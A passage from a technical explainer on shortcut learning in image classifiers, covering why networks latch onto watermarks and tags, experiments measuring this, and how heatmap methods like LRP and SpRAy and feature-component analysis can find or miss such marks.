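The reverse happens if training fits the tag first. A classifier that uses only the tag gives tagged horses a 91% probability of being horses, so each contributes 0.09 instead of 0.5 to the gradient on the shape weights. The 800 untagged horses still contribute 0.55 each, which is enough for the classifier to learn what a horse looks like. If all 1,000 horses had the tag and no cars did, the gradient on the shape weights would shrink as the tag's weight grew.

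*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. It includes a theorem about a simplified network and a class in which every image has one feature but only a fraction $\lambda$ also has a second. Neither feature appears in the other class. If training stops once the network is at least $1-\delta$ confident on every image of the class, its confidence on an image with only the rarer feature is at most

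$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \ln\left((1-\delta)/\delta\right)}}$$

If a fifth of the horse images carry a tag and the model is trained to 99% confidence, the tag alone can raise its confidence in "horse" to at most 71%. If half of them carry a tag, the limit is 91%. The horse's own features therefore reduce how much the model learns to rely on the tag, but 71% is still enough for it to answer "horse" when an image contains a tag and no other useful features.

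In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers marked every image in a set of pet photographs by brightening the dogs and darkening the cats, then trained a standard deep network on them. It scored 100% on test images altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, slightly below chance. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the theory to wide networks, using a linear approximation of how they learn. It proves that when two features help to classify some of the same images, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker.

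A classifier may rely on a shortcut even when a core feature determines the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number was the label itself, and another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The rest were noise. The classifier got every training example right, but its accuracy fell below 40% on a set of examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

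One proposed explanation is that log-loss keeps rewarding higher scores for the right answer, even once the classifier gets it right. A feature with large values can raise the score with a smaller weight than a feature with small values needs. The classifier fitted the training examples where the shortcut was wrong by memorising their noise. The proof applies when the shortcut is wrong on fewer than a tenth of the training examples, so it doesn't cover the tag rule, which is wrong on 820 of the 2,000 horse and car images, or 41%. The proof is more relevant to marks that appear on almost every image of a class.

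### Predictivity and availability

In the gradient example, the classifier already had a weight for the tag. A real network receives only pixels and has to learn its own detectors for tags and horses, and some detectors are easier to learn than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, measured as the share of examples it would classify correctly on its own. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input.

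One study tested how a shortcut's availability affects a network's reliance on it, using artificial data in which two hidden features determined 100 input numbers. The core feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut was right at most that often. The researchers amplified the shortcut's signal to make it more available, then compared each network's reliance on it with that of the best possible classifier. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times and right 85% of the time, deeper networks showed a larger bias, while linear models showed little.

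Hermann and colleagues also analyze networks with one hidden layer theoretically. Let $a$ be a feature's amplification and $\mu$ the distance of each class's average from zero on that feature, which grows with predictivity. Under their approximation, a network with the common ReLU activation is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. High amplification can therefore make up for weak predictivity.

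In images, a larger size can amplify a feature. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label, and trained ResNet-18, a common image network. The network relied more on the larger shape. When the shortcut shape was four times as large as the other, the network relied on it more even if it was less predictive. By this measure, a small tag in a corner should be less available than the horse, which fills much of the picture. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) similarly finds that networks first pick up the features that account for the most variation in the raw pixels, such as a colour that accounted for 25% of it in one set of digits. A small tag on a fifth of one class accounts for very little of this variation.

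A tag is available because it looks the same every time. If it has a fixed shape and position, one weighted sum over its pixels is enough to detect it. Suppose the tag covers 400 pixels and changes the brightness of each by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With those changes as the weights, a tag raises the sum by $400 \times 0.2^2 = 16$. If the background brightness varies independently in each pixel with a standard deviation of 0.25, the sum for untagged pictures has a standard deviation of only $0.25 \times \sqrt{16} = 1$. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs vary together, so the sum varies more and the tag stands out less than in this example. But no single weighted sum can detect a horse, because its pixels change with its pose, colour and distance from the camera. Hermann and colleagues call this second aspect of availability "nesting". A feature is less available when a network must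 undo more nonlinear steps to recover it.

Commonly used image networks apply the same small filters everywhere in the picture, so they can detect a tag wherever it appears. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) shifted their CIFAR-10 training images at random, and the networks still learned the marks. They also found that networks generally learned a random pattern spread over the whole image more easily than a small shape in one place. This fits the arithmetic above, since a pattern over more pixels gives a larger sum.

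Predictivity and availability are not fully separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied a shortcut's correlation with the label and found that its availability rose with the correlation. The same picture mark could therefore be easier to learn in a dataset where it is more closely tied to one class.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions even when more complex ones would fit the data as well or better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A feature that needs only one straight piece is simpler than one that needs several.

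In one experiment, researchers joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph in each image. One class always combined a 0 with a car, and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. They trained four well-known networks on 50,000 of these images. Swapping the photographs between images had no effect on the predictions, but swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on photographs alone. In a separate test on artificial numerical data, networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored complex features that were always right.

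*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualified this result by looking at the leading components of trained networks separately. On the joined images, it found networks that do respond to the photographs. The earlier result was about final predictions, so a network may contain information about the core feature that its predictions don't reflect.

Theoretical work also supports this. In an XOR problem, two inputs together determine the label, but neither alone gives any information about it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) adds a spurious feature that a linear classifier can use, and proves that training then fails to learn the XOR from an amount of data that would otherwise be enough. Part of the bias toward simple functions may come from the network's design rather than from training. *Deep neural networks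 have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews evidence that a network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one, though this effect weakens for some unusual choices of starting weights.

### The cost of a rule in bits

Simplicity and predictivity can pull in opposite directions, and the theories above don't say how much data it takes for one to outweigh the other. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure both in bits. Imagine sending the labels of $N$ images to someone who already has the images. You could send a rule for predicting the labels and then the information needed to correct its mistakes. The total length is

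$$L(p) + N\,c(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule and $c(p)$ the average number of bits per image for the corrections. Their hypothesis is that a trained network uses the features that make this total shortest. A mark rule and a core rule have the same total at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{mark}}}{c_{\text{mark}} - c_{\text{core}}}$$

The tag rule for horses and cars needs 0.93 bits of correction per image, compared with 1 bit without a rule. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tag rule itself takes 20 bits, and that a rule for recognising horses takes 5,000 bits but leaves only 0.10 bits of correction per image. The tag rule then gives the shortest message from about 300 images up to about 6,000, after which the horse rule is shorter. More data therefore favours the core feature, but it doesn't necessarily eliminate the tag. A combined rule takes only about 20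 bits more than the horse rule, so it gives a shorter message once the tag saves more than that in corrections over the whole dataset.

The researchers tested the hypothesis with small networks that classified handwritten digits as below 5 or not. In one experiment, the digit always predicted the correct label, and its colour did so 75% of the time. As expected, the networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on the digit when trained on more.

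Another experiment added a watermark, a column of black and white pixels at the right-hand edge. The images came from two groups in which colour indicated the label in opposite ways, and the watermark showed which group an image belonged to. Colour and watermark together gave the label exactly, while the digit was right only 85% of the time. Each group had 50 watermark patterns, which a network had to memorise to tell the groups apart. The networks relied on the digit when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermark when they had a large amount. More patterns should delay the switch, since they lengthen the rule that combines colour and watermark. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

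By this account, one agency's unchanging tag is easier to learn than a mixture of many sellers' marks. The theory explains less about why a particular mark is simple, because Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a rule from how quickly the same kind of network learns that feature on its own. "Simple" here therefore largely means "quick to learn". They also tested only small networks on toy images.

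### Zebras with a rising share of watermarks

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) tested how common a watermark must be for a network to use it. They used ImageNet photographs of horses and zebras, and added watermarks to some of the zebra images. The text varied and the mark could be in any corner, but its colour and size stayed the same. They trained a separate network for each share of marked zebras, then tested it on clean images and on a watermarked copy of the test set.

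Heatmaps showed a clear influence of the watermark once about 15% of the zebras had one. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share reached 25%, when the networks were 3.6 percentage points more accurate on the watermarked set than on the clean one. At higher shares the gap grew to 50 points. By then the networks used only the watermark and classified every clean image as a horse, so their accuracy was 50% on the clean set and 100% on the watermarked one.

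The logit arithmetic explains much of this pattern. No horse had a mark, so a mark was proof of "zebra" at any share. What changed was the meaning of its absence. If a share $s$ of the zebras is marked, an unmarked image loses $-\ln(1-s)$ from its zebra logit. For a clean zebra that would otherwise get 90%, a classifier that weighs the evidence correctly gives:

| Share of zebras marked | Change in logit when the mark is absent | Probability of "zebra" |
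|---|---|---|
| 15% | −0.16 | 88% |
| 25% | −0.29 | 87% |
| 50% | −0.69 | 82% |
| 90% | −2.30 | 47% |
| 100% | no lower limit | 0% |

Accuracy on a clean test set reveals little about a network's reliance on a watermark until most of the class's training images carry it. About a fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC had a tag, which is in the range where heatmaps of the zebra networks already showed the mark but accuracy hardly changed.

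A network that used only the watermark scored 100% on the watermarked test set, so the horses in that set must have been unmarked. The experiment therefore does not measure how many marked horses the networks would have called zebras, which is the error that should appear first. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a design that would include such cases. It adds small squares to skin and chest images, varies how strongly the squares correlate with the label in training, and distributes them evenly across the classes in the test set.

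Yang and colleagues did measure that error, and found it even when a much smaller share of the training images was marked. They added a pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, and then added it to test images of the other classes. With the strongest random pattern, one to three marked training images noticeably raised the predicted probability of the marked class on many test images. Accuracy on the marked test images was already somewhat lower for networks that had never seen the pattern, since a strong pattern hides part of the picture, and it began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. Accuracy on clean images barely changed.

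The share of a class that must be marked before accuracy suffers depends on which images the test contains. Marking a fraction of 1% of a class can be enough to cause errors on marked images of other classes, whereas accuracy on clean images held up until more than a quarter of the zebras were marked. A few marked images can have this effect because no marked images of other classes offset their contribution to the gradient. In the horse example, by contrast, the 20 tagged cars contributed +10 to the gradient, which limited the tag's weight.

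### Digits on every photograph and symbols on X-rays

In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) wanted to let people publish photographs that would be useless for training a classifier without permission. They blended each class's number, in handwritten digits, into every training image of that class at half strength. They then tested ResNet-18 on clean images.

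On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from above 70% to below 40%, and on ImageNet from above 50% to below 30%. The digits came from different people's handwriting, so the marks in a class varied in shape. Evtimov and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were not the best available even on unmodified data, but they trained all of them in the same way. The experiment compares no marks with marks on every image, so it does not show what share of images must be marked before accuracy falls.

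Chest X-rays provide a case in which the marks were sometimes wrong. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, assigned a symbol to each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart. They stamped symbols on 90% of the training images. Nine tenths of those images got the symbols of the findings the patient had, and the rest got the symbols of the findings the patient did not have. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and tested it on 234 X-rays from another hospital, with these average AUCs:

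| Test images | Trained without symbols | Trained with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No symbols | 0.866 | 0.872 |
| Symbol on every image with the finding | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| Symbol on every image without the finding | 0.865 | 0.001 |

When the symbols were misleading, the network ranked almost every healthy image above every image with the finding. But it did as well on clean images as the network trained without symbols. One reason may be that a tenth of its training images had no symbols, so it still had to learn the signs of disease. The AUC may also fail to reflect some of the harm, as happened when a chest X-ray classifier was moved from NIH to Stanford. If a missing symbol lowers every clean image's score equally, the ranking stays the same, but more patients with the finding fall below a fixed cut-off.

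A symbol was also stronger evidence than one would expect from the 90% figure. A training image with misleading symbols had one for every finding the patient lacked, so an image with just one symbol was misleading only if the patient had all four other findings. Each test image had at most one symbol, so the training data supported relying on it almost completely.

### How closely injected marks resemble natural ones

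Palepu and Beam say that their associations were probably stronger than those in a typical dataset. Their symbols appeared on 90% of the images, and the digits used by Evtimov and colleagues appeared on every image. The horse tags appeared on a far smaller share. These two experiments therefore show what training can do with a very reliable mark. The zebra experiment is closer to the horse case when a smaller share of its images is marked, and Yang and colleagues studied marks much rarer than the horse tags.

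The marks also differ in appearance. A coloured square or a random pattern looks nothing like a photographer's tag. *MiMu* (2025) comes closer by putting copyright words in various styles on one subset of ImageNet and web addresses on another. Hinns and Martens also varied the text of their marks, but all their marks had the same colour and size, whereas real sellers' marks often vary in both.

A more important difference is which images carry the mark. Hinns and Martens placed marks on existing zebra photographs, so the marked and unmarked zebras need not have differed in any other way. The tagged horses in PASCAL VOC, which came from one website, may have shared a camera, a photographer's style or a type of event. If so, the tag and the rest of the picture are not independent within the class, and adding 2.30 to the logit would count some of the evidence twice. A network might also learn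 other traces of the source, as with the hospital tokens. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this with natural images, using surroundings such as autumn scenery or water instead of an added pattern. Ten training images that linked a setting to one class significantly increased wrong answers in five of nine trials.

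## Finding a watermark with heatmaps

Unlike researchers who plant a watermark in a dataset, a developer with an unfamiliar dataset does not know what the mark looks like or where it is, and may have a thousand images of each class to look through. Heatmaps are a common way to search because they can draw attention to a corner of the image that a person checking for horses would ignore.

### Passing the score back to the pixels

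Bach and colleagues made their heatmaps of the horse photographs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The method starts from the score a network gives a class and divides it among the units of the last layer, in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and continues layer by layer down to the pixels. The total should stay the same at every layer, so the pixel values add up to the score.

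Let $x_i$ be the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight connecting it to unit $j$ in the next layer. Its contribution to unit $j$ is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. If $R_j$ is the share, or relevance, of unit $j$, then unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

A single output unit with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and 4 has an output of $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 10$, so the first input receives 6 of the 10 and the second receives 4. If the first input comes from an earlier unit, which got its value of 2 by adding 1.5 and 0.5, those two contributions receive three quarters and one quarter of the 6, or 4.5 and 1.5. The total, including the second input's 4, is still 10.

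Negative weights can make the shares much larger in magnitude than the score they are supposed to explain. With weights of 3 and −5, the output is 1 but the shares are 6 and −5. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used variants of the rule. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator, which keeps the shares from growing too large but loses a little of the score. LRP-αβ divides the positive and negative contributions separately, and with the settings they used, the two inputs would receive 2 and −1. The Fisher vector classifier describes whole patches of an image, so at the last step they spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which makes its heatmaps coarser than the network's.

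Two other families of methods measure how the score responds to changes in the input. Gradient methods measure how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, and occlusion methods remove part of the image and record how far the score falls. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau et al., 2026) gives the formulas for all three families side by side. In the example with weights 3 and 4, the gradients are 3 and 4, so the second input looks more important, while occlusion gives 6 and 4, the same as LRP. If the unit cannot output more than 5, small changes no longer affect it, so both gradients are zero. Removing the first input lowers the output from 5 to 4 and removing the second does not lower it at all, so occlusion gives 1 and 0. LRP divides the 5 into 3 and 2. So does integrated gradients, which averages the gradient while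 the inputs grow from zero to their actual values. Similarly, when a network already predicts "horse" with near certainty, covering either the horse or the tag may change nothing, because the other is enough for the prediction.

### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole class

Looking through hundreds of heatmaps by eye is slow, and a pattern in a few of them is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated the job with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of one class by similarity:

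1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to the same small grid, such as 20 by 20 squares, by adding up the relevance in each square.
3. Link each heatmap to its $k$ most similar ones, where $k$ is about the logarithm of the number of images. Set $w_{ij} = 1$ if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if not.
4. Form the graph's Laplacian, $L = D - W$, where $W$ is the table of links and $D$ has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. Compute the eigenvalues of $L$, the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Lv = \lambda v$ has a solution $v$ other than zero.
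5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a sudden jump. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of clusters.
6. Assign the heatmaps to that many clusters, using the eigenvectors $v$, and look at some images from each.

The eigenvalues of $L$ can be used to count clusters. If $v$ is a list of values, one per heatmap, the $i$-th entry of $Lv$ is $\sum_j w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$, the weighted sum of the differences between heatmap $i$'s value and the values of the heatmaps linked to it. If a group has no links to the rest, we can give its members the value 1 and all other heatmaps 0. Linked heatmaps then always have equal values, so $Lv = 0$. Each separate group therefore adds one eigenvalue of zero.

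Suppose three heatmaps highlight a corner and three highlight the horse, and each is linked to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two clusters. Real groups are rarely so separate. If one link joins the two groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56, and the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised form of $L$ to compare classes of different sizes.

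The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps jumped after the third and again after the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues used these jumps to find the classifier's four ways of predicting "horse", two of which used the tag. When they applied the same procedure to the photographs, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single cluster. The procedure grouped the photographs by scene and colour, so sorting them directly would not have isolated the tag. The deep network's heatmaps also formed a single cluster.

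SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all twenty classes. One cluster of "aeroplane" heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the image. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had extended each photograph by repeating its outermost pixels. For a plane in flight, this usually produced strips of plain blue, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for "aeroplane".

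The strips could act as a shortcut just as a watermark can, and the researchers tested this suspicion on the whole test set. They filled the space with mirrored image content, sky blue, a random colour or random noise, or cropped the photograph to a square instead. Every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score of the aeroplane pictures, with noise lowering it most and sky blue least. On pictures without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the score. The choice of padding mattered more for the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, which have strips at the top and bottom, than for the about 900 upright ones, which have them at the sides. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplane itself and used the strips as extra evidence.

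### A thousand classes

Reading eigenvalues by hand is practical for twenty classes but not for ImageNet's thousand. Anders and colleagues therefore gave each class a separability score, $\tau$. They clustered the class's heatmaps several times, using a different number of clusters each time, and measured how far apart the clusters were relative to the spread within them. The score is the average of these measurements. A person then inspects the classes with the highest $\tau$ first.

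The researchers checked the ranking for the network VGG16 by looking for suspicious features in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign that a class contained such a feature. In the other two sets, the score was hardly better than chance at predicting this, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained one. The check depends partly on the researchers' judgement because they decided what counted as suspicious.

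Several of the clusters contained watermarks. In "carton", one cluster had Chinese characters across the middle of the picture, and a second mark in Latin letters appeared at the bottom right. The Latin mark, which names the online marketplace Alibaba, also appears in many other classes. "Garbage truck" had a watermark in the bottom-left corner, and "mountain bike" had a grey border and a watermark. Other clusters did not involve watermarks. The highest-scoring class was "laptop", where many images showed the same computer from the same angle on a white background, and only the pattern on its lid differed. In "stole", a kind of shawl, the heatmaps highlighted the heads of shop mannequins.

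A well-separated cluster does not always indicate a fault. For "swimming trunks", the researchers computed relevance for the units of an inner layer rather than for the pixels. The two most distinct of the 32 clusters contained ordinary pictures of trunks. The third highlighted men's bare chests, which often appear with trunks but are not part of them.

The coloured digits from the same paper give a rough idea of how often SpRAy is wrong, because the researchers knew which images they had altered. SpRAy gave high scores to six of the ten networks. The colour had badly misled five of these, but it confused the sixth, trained with coloured 1s, much less. SpRAy also missed the network trained with coloured 8s, which often mistook other coloured digits for an 8 but had a score close to zero.

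### Heat on a watermark that gives no information

A more basic objection is that a watermark may light up on a heatmap whether or not the network has learned to associate it with a class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They laid a pale, translucent logo with some text over the upper part of some pictures. It took up about 12% of the image. They prepared three versions of the data:

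- no picture had the watermark;
- 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it, so that it was evidence for "dog";
- half of each had it, so that it said nothing about the class.

They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights, and tested every network on all three kinds of data. These are the average AUCs for ranking dogs above cats:

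| Watermark in training | Test: tied to class | Test: unrelated to class | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to class | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Unrelated to class | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Absent | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

Unlike the networks in the second row, those in the first had learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell by 0.13 when the watermark stopped indicating the class. If heatmaps reveal what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in the first row than in the second.

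Clark and colleagues computed heatmaps with five methods: LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a related method based on averaged gradients) and deconvolution, which runs a network's layers in reverse. They ignored plus and minus signs and compared the average relevance $a$ of the watermark's pixels $\mathcal{W}$ with that of all $D$ pixels in the image:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{W}} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}$$

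A value of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice as much heat as the average pixel. They also applied the formula to the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses only the picture and no network. The averages for watermarked test images were:

| Method | Trained with watermark tied to class | Unrelated | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
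| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The five methods gave that area values between about 1.0 and 1.2 on the same pictures without the watermark. The heatmaps therefore highlighted the watermark in every case, and most strongly for networks trained without it. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW. Whether it had been tied to the class or unrelated to it in training explained only 2% to 3%. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied.

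Part of the reason is how images are stored. In the usual encoding, black is 0 and white is 1. LRP-ε multiplies each pixel's value by a weight, so a black pixel gets no relevance whatever the network has learned, and a pale watermark tends to get a lot. Lapuschkin and colleagues had met the same problem with video games, where a black background would have received no relevance, so they used a different rule for the lowest layer. Clark and colleagues tested the effect by reversing the encoding, so dark pixels had high values. The new networks classified the pictures about as well as before. But with LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, adding the watermark now lowered the heat on the area it covered, even for networks that relied on the watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained with the watermark, while deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra heat.

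Using a watermark can also improve a network's predictions when the mark gives no information about the class. Suppose one pixel contains the brightness of the dog plus that of the watermark, and a nearby pixel contains only the watermark's. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the dog's brightness. Statisticians call the second pixel a suppressor. Heat on it correctly shows that the network uses it, but isn't evidence of a shortcut, and changing the network to ignore it could make its predictions worse. Suppression cannot be the main cause of the heat here, though, because networks trained without the watermark could not have learned this subtraction.

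### How far the objection goes

The result applies to one small network design and to heatmap methods with default settings. The figure of 2% to 3% also makes the heatmaps look less informative than they were, because it includes test images without the watermark, where training could make little difference to the heat in the area the watermark would have covered. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors puts the figure at about 10% to 20% among watermarked images alone, so the heat did contain some information about what the networks had learned. But a developer would need a second network for comparison to see this, and usually has only one, and an RIW of 1.9 could come from a network that relies on the watermark or from one that has never encountered it.

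The heat on an unfamiliar watermark also had some basis, because the watermark did affect some of the networks' scores. Networks trained without it had an AUC of 0.898 on clean pictures and 0.871 when half of each class had the watermark. Clark and colleagues accept that a feature's information and novelty can both contribute to its heat, but they conclude that its visual prominence matters most.

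Earlier results also suggest that heatmaps depend on more than the picture. The heatmaps highlighted the horse tag for the Fisher vector classifier but not for the deep network, although the photographs were the same. The researchers used different LRP rules for the two programs, which may explain some of the difference. In Hinns and Martens's zebra experiment, the watermark stood out clearly in the heatmaps only when about 15% of the training zebras had one. That share would not have mattered if the heat depended only on how prominent the watermark was in the picture.

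The two experiments measured heat differently, which may help explain why they seem to disagree. Hinns and Martens averaged the relevance over the whole watermark before dropping the sign, so positive and negative values cancelled out. Clark and colleagues dropped the signs first. A watermark with both strong positive and strong negative relevance at its edges would therefore score high on Clark and colleagues' measure and low on Hinns and Martens's. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by applying both measures to the same networks.

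Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Clark and colleagues, and researchers still use heatmap methods to look for shortcuts. Schnake and colleagues, who include two members of the team behind SpRAy, break an image down into patterns from a fixed dictionary and calculate how much each pattern contributes to the score. This makes an artifact easier to name, but it does not by itself answer the objection, because the method could still overstate the contribution of a prominent pattern. Their occlusion version comes closer because it subtracts a pattern from the image and measures how the score changes.

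### Marks that the search misses

A heatmap may not show a mark even when the network relies on it. Any method that multiplies by pixel values tends to give faint and dark marks less relevance, as the reversed encoding showed. Shrinking the heatmaps for SpRAy can also hide a small mark, because its relevance is added to that of everything else in the same square. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results for their classes with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50, but the horse tags produced a strong response in one corner.

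SpRAy has difficulty finding a mark that changes position because it compares heatmaps square by square. According to Hinns and Martens, it would probably split such a watermark into several clusters, one for each position. The horse tag already fell into two clusters, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. Their method uses a segmentation program to outline named parts of each image, such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark", and then averages the relevance of each part over many images. In their test, the watermark had the highest average relevance wherever it was in the picture, at 0.0135 compared with 0.0051 for the mane. However, the segmentation program has to recognise the mark as a separate part, which is difficult if nobody suspects it exists.

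SpRAy also needs enough marked images to form a cluster. With 274 horse images, the rule for $k$ links each heatmap to about six others. If only three images have a mark, each has at most two marked neighbours, so most of its links go to unmarked images. Yang and colleagues found that one to three marked training images can be enough to affect predictions, so a harmful mark may be too rare for SpRAy to find. SpRAy can also miss a mark that appears in the same place in every image of a class, because the mark does not divide the heatmaps into groups. Only the average of the heatmaps would reveal it.

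Finally, a heatmap can only highlight what is in the image, so if a classifier misses an untagged horse because the tag is absent, the heatmap cannot show this. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a patch planted in training images. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, could not reveal the patch on a misclassified test image that did not contain it. The paper's method traces the prediction back to regions of the training images, and this did reveal the patch. A developer who uses ordinary heatmaps should therefore apply them to training images and correctly classified test images as well as to the mistakes.

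### Testing a suspect by editing the image

A sensible working rule is to use heatmaps to choose a suspect, then edit images to test it. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with the horse tag and the aeroplane padding. Anders and colleagues did it for several of their ImageNet finds by adding each feature to every validation image from a set of 100 classes. The networks had received some further training on unaltered images. Their accuracy changed as follows:

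| Class | Suspect feature | Effect of adding it to every image |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle | Outlines of the pieces | Accuracy collapsed |
| Carton | Chinese characters in the centre | Clear fall |
| Stole | Mannequin's head | Small fall |
| Garbage truck | Watermark at the bottom left | Very small fall |
| Carton and others | Alibaba mark at the bottom right | Very small fall |

The researchers were surprised that adding the garbage truck watermark to other pictures did little harm, even though it had formed a distinct cluster and received strong relevance. They suggest that the Alibaba mark had little effect because it is small and training often crops off the edges of images. These results do not rule out an influence from either mark, since a mark can raise the score of its class without changing many final predictions. The jigsaw result also needs careful interpretation, because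 the outlines of the pieces are arguably part of what "jigsaw puzzle" means, and laying them over a picture hides some of its content.

The heatmaps of the cat and dog networks looked much the same whether or not the watermark had been tied to the class. Testing the networks on pictures with the watermark equally often on cats and dogs showed the difference much more clearly. The AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.790 for the networks that relied on the watermark and stayed at 0.89 for those that had learned to disregard it as evidence.

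An edit also needs a control, because any bright overlay can change a network's output. The simplest control is a different mark of the same size and brightness in the same place. If the suspect mark raises the score for "horse" on pictures of cars and the control does not, the classifier is responding to that particular mark.

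## Finding a watermark by searching the model's features and the data

Heatmaps can miss a watermark that is faint, rare or present on every image of a class, and they tend to highlight a prominent one whether or not it affects the prediction. Other methods examine the network or the dataset without starting from a heatmap of each image. Some sort the numbers the network computes just before its final scores, or change an image and record how the scores respond. Others use only the dataset, so they can find a suspicious mark before anyone trains a classifier.

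### Components of a class score

A network's feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers (2,048 in ResNet-50). To score a class, the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues) searches these products for groups of training images that differ from the rest of their class in the same way.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of numbers for image $x$ and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. Multiplying them entry by entry gives the products $\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$, and $\bar\psi_k$ is their average over the class's training images. Principal component analysis then finds directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, at right angles to one another, along which the products vary most within the class. Component $l$ contributes

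$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\; v_l \big\rangle$$

to the logit, where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The class's average logit plus all these contributions equals the image's own logit.

Suppose only two products matter for "horse". The horse's shape adds 4 to every image's logit, and a tag adds 2 for the 20% of images that have one, so the products average 4 and 0.4. Only the tag's product varies, so the first component depends only on the tag. It contributes $2 - 0.4 = +1.6$ on a tagged image and −0.4 on an untagged one. Sorting the images by this contribution, largest first, puts the tagged ones at the top.

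In this example, the method would miss the tag if every horse had one, because the tag would not vary and so would have no component. If only 3 of 1,300 horses had one, the variance in the tag's direction would be about 70 times smaller than if a fifth of them did, and the component might rank too low for anyone to look at it.

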